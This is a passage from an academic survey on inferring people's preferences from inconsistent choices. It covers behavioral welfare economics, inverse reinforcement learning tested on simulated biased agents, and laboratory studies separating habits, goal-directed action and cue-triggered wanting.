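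Goldin and Reck call the policy a *frame*, which means much the same as an ancillary condition. They assume that it doesn't affect what customers prefer and that the two groups of customers are otherwise alike. They also assume that a default never pushes anyone towards the opposite choice, and that anyone who would choose the same way under both policies really prefers that option. The 40% who opt in would then also have given permission under the opt-out policy, and the 35% who opt out would also have refused under the opt-in policy. These two groups are the consistent choosers. The share of them who prefer to give permission is

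Y(0) / (Y(0) + 1 − Y(1)) = 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.35) ≈ 0.53

where Y(0) is the share who give permission when they must opt in, and Y(1) the share who do so when they must opt out.

The other 25% of customers go along with the default. The share of all customers who want to give permission is therefore between 40%, if none of this group wants to, and 65%, if all of them do. To extend the 53% to everyone, an analyst must assume *consistency independence*, which means that people's preferences are unrelated to whether the frame sways them.

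Goldin and Reck tested this idea with data from a large health care and insurance firm that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan by default in 1998. Participation rose from 49.1% to 85.9%. By the formula, 63.2% of employees were consistent choosers, and 77.7% of those preferred to enroll. The table shows how the estimate for everyone else depends on what the analyst assumes about them.

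| Assumption about employees who follow the default | Share of them who prefer to enroll | Share of all employees |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | 49.1–85.9% |
| Same preferences as consistent choosers | 77.7% | 77.7% |
| Same preferences as consistent choosers of the same pay, age, sex and race | 70.9% | 75.0% |
| They follow it because too little is at stake for them to justify the effort of choosing | 56.1% | 69.2% |

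The estimate in the second row is probably too high. Groups with more consistent choosers also had more people who preferred to enroll, which is evidence against consistency independence. The last two rows both show a clear majority for enrollment, but they differ by almost 15 percentage points on the employees whose choices depended on the default. All the rows also depend on the assumption that consistent choosers choose what they really prefer. If someone refuses to enroll under either policy only because she overweights the present, the method counts her as really preferring not to save.

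Goldin and Reck suggest learning more about the people who follow the frame by finding something that makes them less sensitive to it without changing what they want. Relieving time pressure might do this. In a hypothetical version of the privacy example, such a change raises the share of customers who choose consistently from 75% to 95%, and the share who consistently give permission from 40% to 45%. The 20% of customers who stopped following the default are therefore less likely to want to give permission: only a quarter of them do, compared with 53% of those who were consistent from the start.

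The time of choosing can also be a frame. Suppose 70% of people pick fruit over a donut when they order a day ahead, but only 30% do so on the spot. The formula implies that half the consistent choosers prefer fruit. Extending this to everyone makes little sense, because the other 40% plan to have fruit and then take a donut. The share of the whole group that prefers fruit is 70% if these people's plans reveal their preferences, and 30% if their choices on the spot do. Consistency independence gives 50%, which is wrong on either view. The method is therefore much more useful for defaults than for impulses, where an observer most needs to understand the inconsistent choosers.

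### The inner rational agent

Rubinstein and Salant assume that an inconsistent person has an underlying ranking, and Goldin and Reck assume that even people who follow the default prefer one of the options. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object to this general approach in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. They use the term "preference purification" for treating departures from rational choice theory as mistakes and trying to reconstruct what people would have preferred if they had reasoned correctly. They argue that anyone who does this implicitly models a person as a rational agent trapped inside an outer psychological layer.

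If there is no such agent, there may be nothing to reconstruct. The woman in the office kitchen could work out by correct reasoning how many calories a donut has, or that she will probably regret it, but not how much to care about the taste. She could reason perfectly and still find whichever snack is closer more appealing, in which case she has no stable ranking of the two for an analyst to uncover.

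The objection has less force against Bernheim and Rangel, who never claim to find an underlying ranking. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bernheim counts this as an advantage because the approach needs no unverifiable assumptions about people's objectives. Anyone who thinks that inconsistent choosers have no preferences worth counting can still use Goldin and Reck's method for the consistent choosers alone.

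The philosopher Daniel Hausman commented on the objection, and in their reply, *On the Econ within* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden acknowledged that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they were criticizing. A later article, *The Econ within or the Econ above*, defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. Her purified preferences could then be a coherent version of the attitudes she has, without a perfect reasoner inside her. This is a good answer to the charge of implausible psychology. But a ranking with fruit first is just as coherent as one with donuts first, so a helper can't decide which to bring from coherence alone.

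Another argument for using models is practical. Anyone who wants to protect people from their mistakes must overrule some choices, and needs a reason for overruling those in particular. Ferreira's *Which choices merit deference* describes the task as finding a reliable "way to disrespect choice", a phrase from the economists Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti. Respecting only choices that stay the same across contexts gives no answer when someone's choice of snack varies. Manzini and Mariotti favor using a model of how the person decides. In some of their models, described by Rubinstein and Salant, she first narrows the menu and then picks the option she prefers from what is left. Such a model gives the analyst a reason not to infer that she prefers her final choice to the options she had already ruled out.

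But the analyst still has to decide which step expresses her preferences. Suppose she rules out anything fried and then takes the sweetest thing left. In a model of this kind, her preference is for sweetness, and the ban on fried food only limits what she considers. But she may have adopted the ban because she cares more about her health than about sweetness, and she would buy the same snacks whether the ban reflects that preference or only limits what she considers.

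## Algorithms tested on simulated biased agents

In a simulation, the researcher chooses the agent's reward function and bias, and can then check whether an algorithm's inferences from the agent's behavior are correct. This check isn't possible with field data, so much of the research on inferring preferences from biased choices uses simulated agents.

### Inferring tastes, beliefs and biases together

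The example of the woman walking to the vegetarian cafe comes from Evans and colleagues, whose program infers her tastes and failings together. The program models a walker with five variables: how much she values each restaurant, which ones she believes are open, how steeply she discounts future rewards, how noisy her choices are, and whether she is consistent, naive or sophisticated. For every combination on a grid, it computes how probable the observed walk would be. The result is a *joint posterior*, which gives a probability to each combination as a whole.

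Each restaurant gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, so a walker can enjoy a donut and then regret it. Suppose a donut is worth 10 on arrival and −10 a step later, while the cafe is worth nothing on arrival and c a step later. The woman discounts hyperbolically with k = 1. Her route to the cafe takes six steps and passes a donut shop after four. Another branch of the donut shop is three steps from her starting point.

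- At the start, the nearer donut is worth 10/4 − 10/5 = 0.5 and the cafe is worth c/8, so she sets out for the cafe only if c is more than 4.
- At the shop window, the donut is worth 10 − 10/2 = 5 and the cafe is worth c/4, so she gives in only if c is less than 20.

A naive walker who heads for the cafe and ends up with a donut must therefore have c between 4 and 20. She likes the cafe better overall, but not enough to resist the donut when she passes the window. A sophisticated walker who takes a detour of three extra steps must have c between 5.5 and 20, because above 20 she could have trusted herself on the short road. These ranges depend on k. At k = 2, the naive walker's range would be about 4.8 to 47, so the program can't estimate how much she likes the cafe without also estimating how steeply she discounts.

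False beliefs could also explain why the woman took the long road. If the noodle shop is closed and she may not know it, she may have wanted noodles and settled for the cafe. In the joint posterior, a strong taste for noodles is likely only together with a belief that the noodle shop is open.

In one case, Evans and colleagues give their program three walks. The woman goes to the donut shop twice and takes the long road to the cafe once. A model without time inconsistency infers that she prefers donuts and treats the cafe walk as noise. Their program gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the cafe, because the detour makes sense for someone avoiding temptation. This conclusion is weak and depends partly on the researchers' prior assumption about how often people take long detours by accident. The probability is higher if they assume that very noisy behavior is unlikely.

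### What human judges can check

Evans and colleagues compared the program with human judges. In the first experiment, 120 people saw two walks that suggested a preference for the cafe, then either the naive or the sophisticated walk. They rated several explanations from 1 to 3. The highest-rated explanations were that the walker gave in to temptation in the naive case and avoided it in the sophisticated one.

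In the second experiment, the judges saw no earlier walks and wrote their own explanations. The naive walk had 31 judges and the sophisticated one had 40. Both the judges and the program now favored false beliefs and simple preferences over time inconsistency as explanations. Temptation was the leading explanation only when people already had reason to think that the walker preferred the cafe.

In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three walks, and 54% of them inferred a preference for the cafe. Evans and colleagues compare this with the program's 0.59, but a split of 27 to 23 could easily happen if people were guessing. The share of people who give an answer is also a different measure from one observer's confidence in it.

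This kind of agreement can show that the program explains behavior as people do in everyday life. If people share normative assumptions, as Armstrong and Mindermann concluded they must, it also suggests that the program contains some of them. But it can't show that the explanations are true, because the walker was fictional and had no real preference to infer. The judges and the program could also make the same mistake, such as attributing a choice to temptation when someone has changed her mind. Evans and colleagues list finding an alternative to human judgments as a priority.

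### Learning the bias instead of assuming it

The restaurant program can find only the biases its designers put in. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the bias from data. They represented the agent's planner by a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy. The network is *differentiable*, meaning that an algorithm can calculate how a small change in its weights or the rewards would change the policy. The algorithm can therefore learn the planner by adjusting the network until it reproduces the agent's behavior, while the rewards stay fixed. It can also keep the network fixed and adjust the rewards to infer what the agent wants.

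Learning the planner and the rewards at once is subject to the impossibility theorem. Shah and colleagues first assumed that an agent plans in the same way in similar environments, but this still allows the reversed explanation, in which the agent pursues the worst outcome of the opposite reward function. They therefore added one of two assumptions. The first is that the researcher knows the agent's rewards on some tasks, so the algorithm can learn the planner from those tasks and use it to infer the rewards on the rest. The second is that the agent is close to optimal, so the network starts out imitating a simulated optimal planner, and the algorithm then adjusts the planner and the rewards together.

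The tests used 8,000 demonstrations on small random mazes, each with a reward or a penalty on seven of its squares. Some simulated agents were naive or sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, and others planned only a few steps ahead or misjudged the chance of slipping sideways. Each also had a noisy version, for a total of twelve agents including the optimal ones. The researchers measured how much of the possible reward a helper would earn by acting on the inferred rewards. They also tested how well each method predicted the agent's actions after the walls moved. The table gives the results for the naive agent without noise.

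| Method | Share of possible reward | Actions predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Learned planner, some rewards known | 91.1% | 58.6% |
| Learned planner, started near optimal | 87.5% | 61.8% |
| Learned planner, neither assumption | 2.6% | 71.1% |
| Network that assumes optimality | 86.4% | 60.1% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann rationality | 74.4% | 59.4% |
| Exact planner that assumes near-optimality | 96.1% | 24.9% |

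The method that predicted actions most accurately recovered almost none of the reward, while the least accurate method recovered the most. High accuracy is hard to reach because many squares have several equally good moves, but the contrast still confirms Steinhardt and Evans's warning against judging a model by how well it predicts actions.

Averaged over all twelve agents, the two learned planners earned 89.5% and 86.4% of the possible reward, compared with 79.7% when assuming Boltzmann rationality and 67.0% when assuming optimality. Learning the bias therefore helped, but Shah and colleagues concluded that the approximate network lost more reward than learning the bias gained. For an optimal agent, an exact planner recovered 98.1% of the reward, while the learned planners recovered between 86% and 89%.

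Their results favor learning more than that conclusion suggests. The exact planner scored highest on every agent without noise, but it recovered less than 10% of the reward from two of the noisy ones, and its average over all twelve was only 71.9%. The test may also have understated the harm of wrongly assuming that an agent is optimal. Shah and colleagues suspect that this assumption did well on some biased agents because those agents eventually reached the best square, and a helper needs to know little more than where that square is.

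Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) drop the planner in *Supervised Reward Inference*. They train a network on examples of behavior paired with known rewards, so that it predicts rewards directly from behavior. They prove that, with enough data, this does as well as any method could, and it came close to the best possible score on the benchmark from Shah and colleagues. It also works when people gesture towards a goal instead of pursuing it. But the training examples must come from the same kind of behavior the system will be used on, and somebody must know the rewards behind them.

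A researcher can know a person's reward by assigning her a task, but assigned tasks may leave out the behavior that matters. A woman told to fetch a salad has little reason to stop for a donut. From her walks, the network would learn how she gets lost, but very little about how she gives in to temptation when she sets the goal herself.

### When mistakes carry information

*Human irrationality* gives evidence that some kinds of irrational behavior are often easier to learn from than perfectly rational behavior. The paper starts from the equation a rational planner uses, in which the value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. It changes one part of the equation at a time to produce different biased agents, such as ones that are noisy, over-optimistic, short-sighted, loss-averse or convinced that they control random events. The learner is always told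 which type of agent it is watching.

In small random environments with 64 possible reward functions, the learner inferred the reward better from an irrational agent than from a rational one when each kind of irrationality was set to the strength that most helped inference. Loss aversion was the only exception. Extreme strengths often made inference worse.

A driver's mistakes can help a learner infer her reward function. In one simulation, the driver has one of four reward functions, which differ in how much weight they give to speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between two cars whichever function she has, so the learner finds out almost nothing. A driver who plans three steps ahead also merges if speed matters little to her, but overtakes by going off the road if it matters a lot. Watching her gives the learner about half of the information needed to identify her reward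 function.

The paper also proves that Boltzmann-rational behavior can fully reveal an agent's preferences in cases where perfectly rational behavior reveals nothing about them. A perfectly rational agent always chooses the better of two options, however small the difference. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses the better option more often as the difference grows, so an observer who knows β can infer the size of the difference from how often the agent chooses each option.

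All this requires a correct model of the agent's mistakes. When the learner wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the behavior and kept its prior beliefs. But it often did better than under the Boltzmann assumption when it modeled the right kind of irrationality at the wrong strength, or mistook one of two kinds of short-sightedness for the other. These results are more hopeful than the worst-case results on misspecification, but each bias tested differed from rational planning in only one respect.

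### Mistakes that repeat

Boltzmann rationality treats each choice as a fresh draw, while real people tend to make the same mistake again. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* gives the example of a commuter who takes route A four days running, although route B is shorter and the observer knows that she wants the shorter one. The Boltzmann model still predicts B on the fifth day. The paper instead spreads its probability over whole policies:

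P(π) ∝ exp(β J(π))

where J(π) is the total reward that policy π is expected to earn. Good policies are more likely, but the commuter is assumed to have one policy and stick to it. After four trips by route A, the policies that favor A have gained most of the probability, and the model predicts A.

The paper tested the policy distribution on recordings of people playing *Overcooked*, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup. Boltzmann rationality predicted the players' moves no better than chance in any of the three kitchens. The policy distribution adapted to each player within a game of less than three minutes, and predicted moves almost as well as a model trained on many other people's games.

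The reward was known throughout, since everyone was trying to deliver soup, and the paper leaves inferring rewards to future work. A small calculation shows what might happen when the reward is unknown. Suppose the observer doesn't know which route the commuter likes and sees her take A four times. Under the Boltzmann model, those four choices are 16 times as likely if she strongly prefers A as they are if she is indifferent. Under the policy distribution, with the paper's setting for how consistent people are, they are only about 2.7 times as likely, because an indifferent person would probably repeat herself anyway. After a hundred days of taking A, the ratio is still only about 5.

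This would correct the Boltzmann model's overconfidence about what a woman wants when she keeps giving in at the shop window. But the model would then learn little from any repeated choice, including that of someone who eats donuts every day because she loves them.

### People who are still learning

People also make mistakes because they haven't yet learned what they like, as when someone tries several film genres before settling on thrillers. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* gives methods for inferring such a person's preferences, along with limits on what an observer can infer about them.

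Suppose first that the observer assumes only that her average shortfall disappears over time. The observer can predict that her best option is the one she chose last. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and her total shortfall after T choices is at most f(T), the observer's total shortfall is at most 1 + f(T).

The observer can't count on learning more than this. For example, a woman who eats at the cafe every day from the start has no regret whether the cafe is worth 1 and a donut is worth 0, or both are worth one half. Since she behaves the same way in both cases, any estimate of her rewards must be far from the truth in at least one of them, however long the observer watches.

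If the observer instead assumes that she makes Boltzmann choices based on estimates that approach her true rewards, the observer tracks how often she picks each option and inverts the Boltzmann formula to estimate her rewards. If her total estimation error grows no faster than √T, the observer's average error falls roughly as 1/√T. The guarantee is weak for options she rarely picks, and it requires the observer to know β. Some related guarantees, including one for predicting her best option, remain conjectures for this learner.

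Both models assume that experience corrects the mistakes, which is plausible for someone exploring films but less so for someone who has passed the same donut shop for years. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies errors that experience doesn't correct. Its user repeatedly chooses among options that succeed or fail at unknown rates. She misperceives the outcomes, but updates her beliefs correctly given what she perceives.

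Suppose one restaurant serves a good meal 80% of the time and another 40%, and a diner remembers half of her bad meals as good. She remembers the rates as 90% and 70%. An unbiased diner with the same starting beliefs would produce the same pattern of visits if the restaurants' true rates were 90% and 70%. An observer who sees only the visits and has no independent knowledge of the restaurants cannot tell the two diners apart.

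Biechy and colleagues show how to detect *confirmation bias*, where people discount bad outcomes more heavily the more confident they already are. This bias can keep a user on an inferior option forever. The observer makes the user's chosen option fail several times in a row. An unbiased user loses confidence in the option and switches, while a confident biased user discounts the failures and stays. They prove that if the user is confident enough at the start, a finite run of failures shows whether she is biased with any desired reliability. The same test can be useless for detecting a bias that doesn't depend on beliefs, and it is not known whether passive observation could ever reveal confirmation bias.

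However, the test compares only two explanations. A diner who keeps returning after a string of bad meals may be biased, but she may also go out of habit or because she likes the company, and the model includes neither possibility.

### The researcher chooses the bias

In all these simulations, researchers choose a bias, generate behavior from it and test only whether an algorithm can identify it, usually from a short list of candidates. Peysakhovich, for example, simulated his dieter with the same equations that his learner used. None of the simulations includes a surge of motivation triggered by a sight or smell, so a learner trained on them would probably mistake such a surge for steep discounting, noise or a real taste for donuts.

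Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, infer which objects a driver tends to notice. Their traffic scenes were recorded on real roads, but the drivers are simulated. Cao, Wu and Xu (2024), in *Inference of Utilities and Time Preference in Sequential Decision-Making*, give conditions under which an automated financial adviser could infer both what a client values and how she discounts the future, even if her discounting isn't exponential. However, the learning algorithm they test on numerical examples assumes exponential discounting, which excludes clients whose plans are inconsistent over time.

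Fitting a model to real choices can also make people appear to have a bias they don't have. In many experiments, people seem to learn more from good news than from bad, and more from news that confirms an earlier choice. Researchers usually measure this by fitting a model with a constant learning rate for each kind of news. *Bias or Optimality?* (2025) fitted such a model to a simulated agent that learned by Bayes' rule and had no bias, and still found both biases. A Bayesian agent learns less from each new result as its evidence accumulates, and fitting constant rates can make that decline look like a bias toward good news. The paper therefore questions whether people really have these biases or the model creates them.

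*Human irrationality* explains why researchers can't just replace the simulated agents with people. To score the algorithm, they would need each person's true reward function, which they could only infer from what she does or says about herself. If they misjudged the biases that affect her actions or reports, an algorithm that made the same misjudgment would get a perfect score.

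## Laboratory tests that separate habits from goal-directed action

An experimenter can't directly observe how much a rat values a food pellet, but can make the pellet less valuable and see whether the rat still works for it. Psychologists call this standard test for a habit *outcome devaluation*. The experimenter first trains an animal to work for a reward, such as by pressing a lever for food. Next, away from the lever, the experimenter lowers the food's value by letting the animal eat its fill or by making the animal ill after it eats the food. Finally, the experimenter gives the animal access to the lever again, but pressing it no longer delivers anything.

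In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. For some rats, they then paired the pellets with injections of lithium chloride, which causes nausea, until the rats ate fewer pellets. Other rats received the pellets and injections at separate times. When the rats could press the lever again, those that had learned to associate the pellets with illness pressed it less than the others.

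The last step has to happen without food. If pellets still arrived, a rat could discover directly that pressing now led to something unpleasant, and even a pure habit would weaken. Without pellets, the illness can affect pressing only if the rat knows that the lever produces pellets and can judge them by its current needs, as de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) explain in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*. These two conditions define goal-directed action.

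After much longer training, rats keep pressing for food they no longer want. López, Soto and Bura (2016) trace this finding to a 1982 paper by Adams but also cite a later study with conflicting results.

Training records alone would not distinguish the two kinds of rat. Both press the lever and eat the pellets, so an IRL algorithm would infer that both press because they want pellets. The devaluation test creates a situation in which they behave differently. The impossibility theorem still applies, since someone could insist that the persistent rat enjoys pressing levers, but rejecting that explanation requires only a mild assumption.

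### How a stored value outlives its reward

Computer scientists have their own version of the distinction. Shahar, Hauser and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the reliability of model-based decision-making estimates in the two-stage decision task*, describe a *model-free* system, which relies on values stored from the past outcomes of each action, and a *model-based* system, which considers what each action leads to. Researchers call the stored numbers *cached values*. For a single choice followed by a reward, the updating rule in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* reduces to

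Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

where Q is the action's cached value, r is the reward that has just followed it, and α is the learning rate.

Suppose the woman gets a reward of 10 from each donut and α is 0.2. After twenty visits to the shop, the cached value of going in has risen from 0 to about 9.9, while the cached value of going to the cafe is 6. Then she eats a bad donut at a friend's house, and donuts become worth 0 to her. If she uses a model, she works out that the shop leads to a donut she doesn't want, so she goes to the cafe. If she relies on cached values, she still goes to the shop, because its value hasn't changed since her last visit. Over the next three visits the value drops to 7.9, then 6.3, then 5.1. She switches to the cafe only then, when the shop's value has fallen below 6. An observer who assumes that she plans will count all three visits as evidence that she still wants donuts.

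### The two-step task

A devaluation test changes an outcome's value once, while *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) uses a task in which values keep changing. On each of 201 trials, a person chooses between two symbols, A and B. A leads to one screen, say a pink one, 70% of the time and to a blue one 30% of the time. B does the reverse. On the screen that appears, the person chooses between two more symbols, each with its own chance of paying out money. These chances drift slowly during the experiment.

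The two strategies lead to different behavior when a choice leads to the less usual screen. Suppose someone chooses A, lands on blue and wins. A model-free learner credits A with the win and becomes more likely to choose it again. A model-based learner raises her estimate of blue's value, which favors B because B leads to blue more often. If that estimate rises by 0.10, the value of A rises by 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.03 and the value of B by 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.07.

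| After choosing A | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, win | More likely to repeat A | More likely to repeat A |
| Unusual screen, win | More likely to repeat A | Less likely to repeat A |
| Usual screen, no win | Less likely to repeat A | Less likely to repeat A |
| Unusual screen, no win | Less likely to repeat A | More likely to repeat A |

Seventeen people took part, and as a group they showed both patterns. Winning made them more likely to repeat their first choice, but the size of this effect depended on which screen that choice had led to. Daw and colleagues fitted a weighted mixture of the two strategies to each person's choices. The median weight was 61% on the model-free values and 39% on the model-based ones.

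Daw and colleagues also scanned people's brains during the task. Activity in the ventral striatum reflected both model-based and model-free values, in proportions that matched people's choices. The researchers had expected it to reflect only model-free values, since earlier work had linked the region to model-free learning. The result led them to question whether the brain has a separate model-free learner.

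### Planning with the wrong model

The model-free weight may also partly reflect confusion about the task. Hare and Feher da Silva (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, argue that people who misunderstand the task can plan carefully and still look model-free. In their blog post *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, they say they began to suspect this during a study of habits, when rewards affected participants' choices in a way that neither a model-free nor a model-based strategy could explain. They decided that people had misunderstood the instructions, so they rewrote the instructions as a story. In one version, participants travel by magic carpet to play music for genies, and the story explains why they sometimes end up on the wrong mountain.

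People seemed to plan much more when the task came with a story. In a conference poster, Feher da Silva and Hare (2018) report a median model-based weight of 0.76 for the magic carpet version and 0.79 for a spaceship version. The median was 0.39 in the original experiment and 0.27 in a replication with 206 people. However, only 45 people took part in the two story versions.

The poster also describes simulated agents that always planned, but with a faulty model of the task. One wrongly believed that choosing a particular first symbol halved the value of everything on the next screen. Another learned much more from usual screens than from unusual ones. The standard analysis classified both as mixtures of model-based and model-free learning. Because it assumes that anyone who plans has a correct model of the task, it attributed the effects of their false beliefs to a second learning system.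 The same kind of misspecification leads an observer to misread a walk to a closed cafe.

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake, because some model-free strategies produce choices that look like planning. *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* warns that changing the task's structure can change the choices expected from each strategy, so the pattern in the table may not apply to every variant.

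Misunderstanding probably isn't the whole explanation, though. A preregistered replication gave 59 people the magic carpet story and again found a mixture of the two strategies, even after excluding everyone who had failed a comprehension question. A second group of 59 saw each symbol in the same place every time, so they could associate it with a particular hand movement. Winning had a somewhat larger effect on whether this group repeated their first choice, as expected if stable movements encourage habits. But the evidence was weak (p = 0.039, one-sided), and the fitted weight hardly changed.

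People may also plan more when planning is more useful. Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025), in *When models matter*, conclude that the demands of the environment guide which strategy people use. If so, an observer who estimates the weight a person gives to planning in one setting can't safely apply that estimate in another.

### Five failures to create a habit

In 2009 Tricomi and colleagues reported that people, like rats, became less sensitive to devaluation after longer training. Their experiment was still the only one to have shown this in humans when de Wit and colleagues published five attempts of their own. The last two closely copied the 2009 procedure.

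| What people did | Number of people | Training compared | How the outcome lost its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressed pedals to avoid shocks | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal | Experimenter disconnected the electrodes on one wrist |
| Pressed pedals to avoid loud noises | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | Experimenter removed one earpiece |
| Pressed keys for coins worth points | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per signal | Instructions said some coins would now cost points |
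| Pressed keys for M&Ms or Fritos | 64 | About 1,900 or 8,600 presses | People ate one snack until they wanted no more |
| Pressed keys for M&Ms or popcorn | 51 | About 2,100 or 11,400 presses | People ate one snack until they wanted no more |

None of the five experiments showed that more training made people less sensitive to devaluation. In the first experiment, responses fell by 74% for the disconnected wrist and by 2% for the other. The noise experiment came closest to showing an effect of training (p = 0.062), but people with the most training adjusted no worse than people with the least.

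De Wit and colleagues don't conclude that people lack habits. Participants kept making some responses for devalued outcomes, particularly in the snack experiments. Three days may be too short, since one diary study they cite found that an everyday habit took 66 days to form on average, with a range of 18 to 254. Most of these tasks also offered a choice of responses, and rats that can choose between two responses stay goal-directed even after long training. Participants in the 2009 study were lying in a noisy brain scanner, which may have made planning harder.

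Some evidence from outside the laboratory looks very much like habit. In a field experiment that de Wit and colleagues describe, people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema tended to eat it there even when it was stale. The strength of the habit did not predict how much stale popcorn people ate in a meeting room. A choice-based learner with data only from the cinema would infer that people with the habit liked stale popcorn.

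When someone persists after devaluation, the test can't show whether her habit is strong or her planning is weak. Earlier research found that people with obsessive-compulsive disorder were more likely than others to keep avoiding a shock that could no longer happen, but only after extended training. De Wit and colleagues suggest that both groups may have acquired the habit and that those without the disorder were better able to override it. This matters for inferring preferences because weak planning can also affect choices that have never become routine.

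Some later experiments have succeeded in inducing habits in people. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* used a phone game that people played in their daily lives. Longer training made players less sensitive to devaluation. But the most engaged players were more likely to remain goal-directed, even though they had trained more and won more rewards. So an observer can't identify habits just by counting repetitions.

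*Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) describes a task that produced inflexible responses in a single session of about an hour. The first version excluded roughly half of participants. A revised version excluded about 30%, but the effect of training became slightly less reliable. According to the paper, nobody has yet checked whether the task predicts people's habits in everyday life.

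### Habits that store no value

Many researchers have treated model-free learning as the mathematical description of habit, but measures of the two don't match well. De Wit and colleagues cite two studies in which people who planned more in the two-step task also adjusted better to devaluation. People's model-free scores were unrelated to how well they adjusted. In the phone experiment, an exploratory analysis found that model-free learning was associated with goal-directed behavior, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

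*Habits without values* (2019), by Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig, proposes a different mechanism. In their model, taking an action strengthens the tendency to take it again, whatever the result. A simple version of the rule is

H ← H + α(a − H)

where H is the strength of the habit and a is 1 if the person has just taken the action and 0 if she has done something else. This looks like the rule for cached values, but it contains no reward. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues point out that it is closer to an older view in psychology, which held that habits form through repetition even when nothing rewards them.

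The model reproduces the main laboratory findings about habits. A habit of this kind survives devaluation because it never depended on the outcome's value. It also survives *contingency degradation*, in which the experimenter breaks the link between the action and the reward. The model also explains why people often repeat a choice for no apparent reason. Daw and colleagues' participants, for example, tended to stay with their previous first choice whether or not it had been rewarded. *Study suggests habits formed by repetition not reward* (The Brown Daily Herald, 2019) reports that the researchers tested the model by simulation and not on living creatures, so all of this evidence is indirect.

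If the model is right, a learner that fits a reward function to a habit will infer rewards that don't reflect any preference. Suppose the cafe closes for a hundred working days, and the woman eats donuts because nothing else is open. With α = 0.05, her donut habit rises from 0 to 0.99, while her cafe habit stays at 0. If her choices follow the Boltzmann formula with H in place of Q and β = 1.39 when the cafe reopens, she will at first eat donuts on about 80% of days. An observer who assumes ordinary Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 will infer that a donut is worth 1.39 units more to her than a cafe meal. If the donut shop had closed instead, the observer would have inferred an equally strong preference for the cafe.

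A cached value would have been more informative than a value-free habit, which records only what she did. Cached values can be out of date, but they record how rewarding an action used to be. If each donut had given her a reward of only 2, the cached value would have settled near 2, and she would have gone back to the cafe as soon as it opened.

People often start a routine for a reason, so a habit may still be evidence of what they wanted when they had a free choice. To use that evidence, though, an observer needs to know what the person's options were when the habit formed and whether their goals have changed since, and purchase records rarely include either.

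A devaluation test could help the observer decide which of her choices to use when inferring her goals. If she stops going to the shop when donuts lose their appeal, her earlier visits probably depended on wanting donuts. If she keeps going, whether from habit or because of a cue-triggered "want", the observer should not treat the visits as evidence that donuts are still among her goals.

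## Experiments on cue-triggered wanting and what they identify

To study cue-triggered "wanting" separately from habit, psychologists train an animal to expect a reward after a cue, whatever the animal does, then observe how the cue affects its behavior. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* lists three signs that a cue has gained incentive salience: the animal approaches the cue, works to make it appear, and tries harder to get the reward when the cue is present. The extra effort matters most for inferring preferences, because observers often treat effort as a measure of how much someone wants the outcome.

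### Pressing harder when the light comes on

The usual test of this extra effort is *Pavlovian-instrumental transfer*. In some sessions an animal learns that an action earns a reward, and in others it learns that a cue predicts the same reward. The experimenter then presents the cue while the animal is free to act. The animal had never performed the action with the cue present before this test, so a habit linking the two can't explain any increase in effort.

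Wyvell and Berridge (2000), in *Intra-Accumbens Amphetamine Increases the Conditioned Incentive Salience of Sucrose Reward*, used this test to study dopamine. Their rats spent 14 daily sessions learning to press a lever for sucrose pellets, while a second lever did nothing. Then, with the levers locked, a light came on 50 times for 30 seconds each, followed each time by three free pellets. A control group received the same number of lights and pellets, but at unrelated times. Before each test, the researchers injected either amphetamine, which increases dopamine activity, or an inactive solution into the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the brain. During the test, the light came on five times and pressing earned nothing, so the rats could not discover that sucrose had become better.

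The light made the trained rats press the sucrose lever more, and amphetamine strengthened this effect. The drug increased pressing on that lever by up to 400% while the light was on, but had no statistically reliable effect on it while the light was off. The drug also did not change how the control group responded to the light.

The light was built into the lever, so it might have just drawn the rats towards the lever. Wyvell and Berridge therefore trained another group with sounds from speakers on the wall. Amphetamine still more than doubled pressing while the sound paired with sucrose played.

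To test whether the drug also made sucrose more pleasant, they squirted a bittersweet solution into the mouths of 11 other rats and counted reactions such as tongue protrusions and paw licks. These reactions become more common under many of the conditions that make people rate a taste as more pleasant. The same doses of amphetamine that had made rats work harder for sucrose did not increase these reactions, and may have slightly reduced them.

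The effect is not unique to drugs that act on dopamine. *Nucleus accumbens corticotropin-releasing factor increases cue-triggered motivation for sucrose reward* reports that injecting a stress-related peptide into the same region produced a very similar increase, again only while the cue was present.

An observer who measured the rats' desire for sucrose by how much they pressed would get very different estimates within the same half hour. Wyvell and Berridge argue that amphetamine had not given the rats a lasting expectation of better sucrose, since pressing fell back when the light cue ended. But the rats may have expected more sucrose only while the light was on, because it had always signaled pellets.

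### From disgust to attraction in a day

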